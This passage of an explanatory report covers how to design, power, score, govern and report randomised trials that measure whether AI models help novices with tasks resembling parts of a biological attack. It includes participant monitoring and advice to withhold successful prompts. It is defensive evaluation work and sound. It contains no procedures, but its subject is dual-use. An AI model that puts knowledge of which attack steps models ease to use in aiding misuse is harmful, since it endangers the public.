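Scoring the steps is a second safeguard. Suppose only 2% of the control arm and 5% of the AI arm finish, but 40% and 60% get at least halfway. About 95 people per arm are enough to detect the difference in how many get halfway. Analysing the number of steps each person completed uses even more of the data. When Hong and colleagues modelled progress this way, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

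The plan could make the number of steps completed the main outcome if fewer than 8% of participants in both arms combined finish. Staff can check the combined rate without learning which arm did better. But if the last step is the hardest and AI doesn't help with it, a model could help participants complete many more steps without making a successful attack more likely.

The team also has to score what people actually did. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the AI arm's chats and laboratory notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. On one task, the original scoring counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen the right ones. But many had requested several options, and the notebooks showed that only 33 used the right materials in their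 last attempt. Of those 33, 29 also used a suitable method.

Twelve people succeeded at that task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. The 21% figure makes lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, but the 41% figure suggests that wrong choices, often based on the models' advice, stopped many people earlier. The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone.

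### A version with 40 people and three weeks

A small team shouldn't just shrink the full trial. With 20 people per arm and true success rates of 10% and 25%, the smaller trial would have only about a one-in-seven chance of finding a significant difference. Three weeks is also too short to train novices.

The team should instead recruit people who know little about the subject but already pass the AI test. If a fifth of applicants pass, testing about 200 will yield about 40 participants. Everyone gets a day of search practice, in case they are rusty, and then does ten short computer-based tasks, five with AI and five without, in random order. Comparing each person's results with and without AI makes good use of a small sample.

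The small trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an average uplift of 13 or 14 percentage points. This assumes that success rates are near 50%, that differences between people account for 30% of the variation in results, and that uplift varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points.

A large uplift in this trial would be good evidence that the model helps practised users plan and solve problems. That could justify extra safeguards while the developer runs a larger trial. But the team could no longer claim to know:

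- how much three months of preparation would help a novice, because its participants chose to become skilled on their own
- whether people could complete a long laboratory project
- whether uplift depends on AI skill, because everyone passed the same test
- that the model is safe, because a low result on short tasks could hide a larger effect on long ones

### How developers and laws use uplift evidence

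Developers mostly use uplift evidence to decide which safeguards a model needs. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights once a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have reached its lower threshold, then released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable model.

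Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) later described a similar arrangement for the next version. Anyone can use the model with strong safeguards in place, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for a less restricted version. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't necessarily stop a release.

Laws are less specific. Paskov and colleagues report that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. They describe these laws as covering evaluations in general rather than uplift trials in particular, though they cite the EU's code of practice among official documents that discuss such trials.

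Before the trial, the developer and the trial team should agree on a number that counts as "significantly help". McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and that they report when they set those scores. Their standard covers automated tests, but the same rule would make the results of uplift trials harder to explain away.

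| Result | What it suggests | What it implies for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift after preparation but not before | The model helps people who have learned to use it | Treat the threshold as reached for publishing weights or setting long-term safeguards, even if beginners gain nothing now |
| Uplift both before and after | The model helps people with little skill | Treat the threshold as reached now, and have safeguards in place before release |
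| No clear uplift at either time | The model may not help, or the trial may be too small | Stay below the threshold only if the interval excludes an uplift large enough to matter |
| Model alone far ahead of everyone | People are failing to use much of what the model can do | Don't rely on a low uplift, because better software or an agent could close the gap |

The fourth result can occur alongside any of the others. It is most worrying when the obstacles to an attack are mainly problems a computer can solve, because a model that plans well still can't do the laboratory work. A model can give substantial help even when its users don't get everything they could from it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, and the models alone often did better than the novices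 using them.

The third result is the easiest to misread. If 10% of people succeeded in both arms, with 120 people in each, the confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −8 to 8 points. The trial would need about 140 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point uplift when the true uplift is zero, and about 570 per arm to have the same chance of ruling out a 5-point uplift. Showing that a model is safe can therefore take far more people than showing that it is dangerous. The developer should decide in advance how it will handle an inconclusive result, because otherwise it will be tempted to treat it as a pass.

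Even a precise finding of no uplift applies only to the model tested. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 made several important mistakes that 2026 models don't make, and coped much worse with poorly written prompts. If newer models need less careful prompting, more trials may find uplift in beginners too. The developer should also consider other evidence, since any one trial covers only a few of the ways an attack could happen.

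### Protecting participants and the public

This trial would teach 120 people over three months to use an unrestricted model for work that resembles part of a biological attack. To reduce the risk, it would use harmless materials and tasks that don't fit together into a single procedure, as Hong and colleagues did. It therefore couldn't show whether people could combine the steps, which may be one of the hardest parts of a real project.

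Participants use the model only on site, on the trial's laptops, and staff monitor their chats. Anyone who asks for help with something dangerous loses access, and a security adviser reviews the case. The team could also admit only people with security clearances, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that these people may know more about the subject than many attackers would.

Before recruiting anyone, the team needs approval from an institutional review board, which protects participants. The board should check that participants know staff will record their chats, they may have to work without AI, and they can leave without losing pay they have earned. The guidelines suggest offering the control group AI access afterwards. In this trial, the control group should get the AI course and the public version of the model, not the unrestricted one.

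A review board may not have the expertise to judge risks to people outside the trial, so the team also needs a biosafety committee for the laboratory work and an advisory board of security and subject experts. Hong and colleagues' advisory board assessed the risks of publishing the trial and authorised publication. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, each had a representative on that board. The funders had no authority over the design, but letting them advise on publication without giving them a vote would better protect the trial's independence.

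Interviewees told Paskov and colleagues that they didn't expect to publish three of the 16 studies they discussed, for commercial or security reasons. Complete secrecy makes it hard for anyone to find mistakes. The guidelines recommend publishing participants' data, the study materials and the AI prompts, but full openness has risks too.

The team should publish its recruitment methods, training hours, skill scores, sample sizes and overall results. It should withhold the chats, the prompts that worked and which steps the model made easier, since those could guide an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing that body's statement about them. Giving trusted outsiders this kind of access is valuable. SecureBio and RAND's work with Hong and colleagues' chats changed the explanation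 of why people failed.

### Reporting how skilled the participants were

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for design, analysis, reporting and publication, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They are meant to help show whether a trial measures the right thing, compares its groups fairly, produces results that apply beyond its participants, has strong enough statistics and can be checked by others. Nobody has tested whether following the guidelines improves trials, and a small team may struggle to meet them all.

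The guidelines expect AI skill and subject knowledge to be the two characteristics that most change the effect of AI, so a report that leaves out either is hard to interpret. They also offer a template for stating results. If the worked trial found success rates of 10% and 25%, its main claim could read as follows:

> Among adults with some university science and little laboratory experience, assignment to 120 hours of preparation with this model rather than with internet search raised completion of four proxy tasks by 15 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 24). The result may not apply to other models, full-time preparation or people who already work in laboratories.

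The checklist below covers the guidelines most relevant to proficiency. McCaslin and colleagues would add what training participants received in using AI and whether the model's safeguards were on.

| Guideline | What to report |
|---|---|
| 10 | The AI skill and subject knowledge of the people the trial is meant to represent, and how closely each arm matched them |
| 20 | Any skill requirements for entry, and how many people applied, joined, finished and entered the analysis |
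| 33 | Earlier AI use, AI skill and subject knowledge, all measured before the random draw |
| 12 | Whether the draw took account of skill, and how well it balanced the arms |
| 13 | How much each person used their assigned tools, and any AI use in the control arm |
| 8 | Whether uplift differed by skill, tested directly, and whether the team planned that test in advance |
| 9 | Whether the trial had enough people to detect such a difference |
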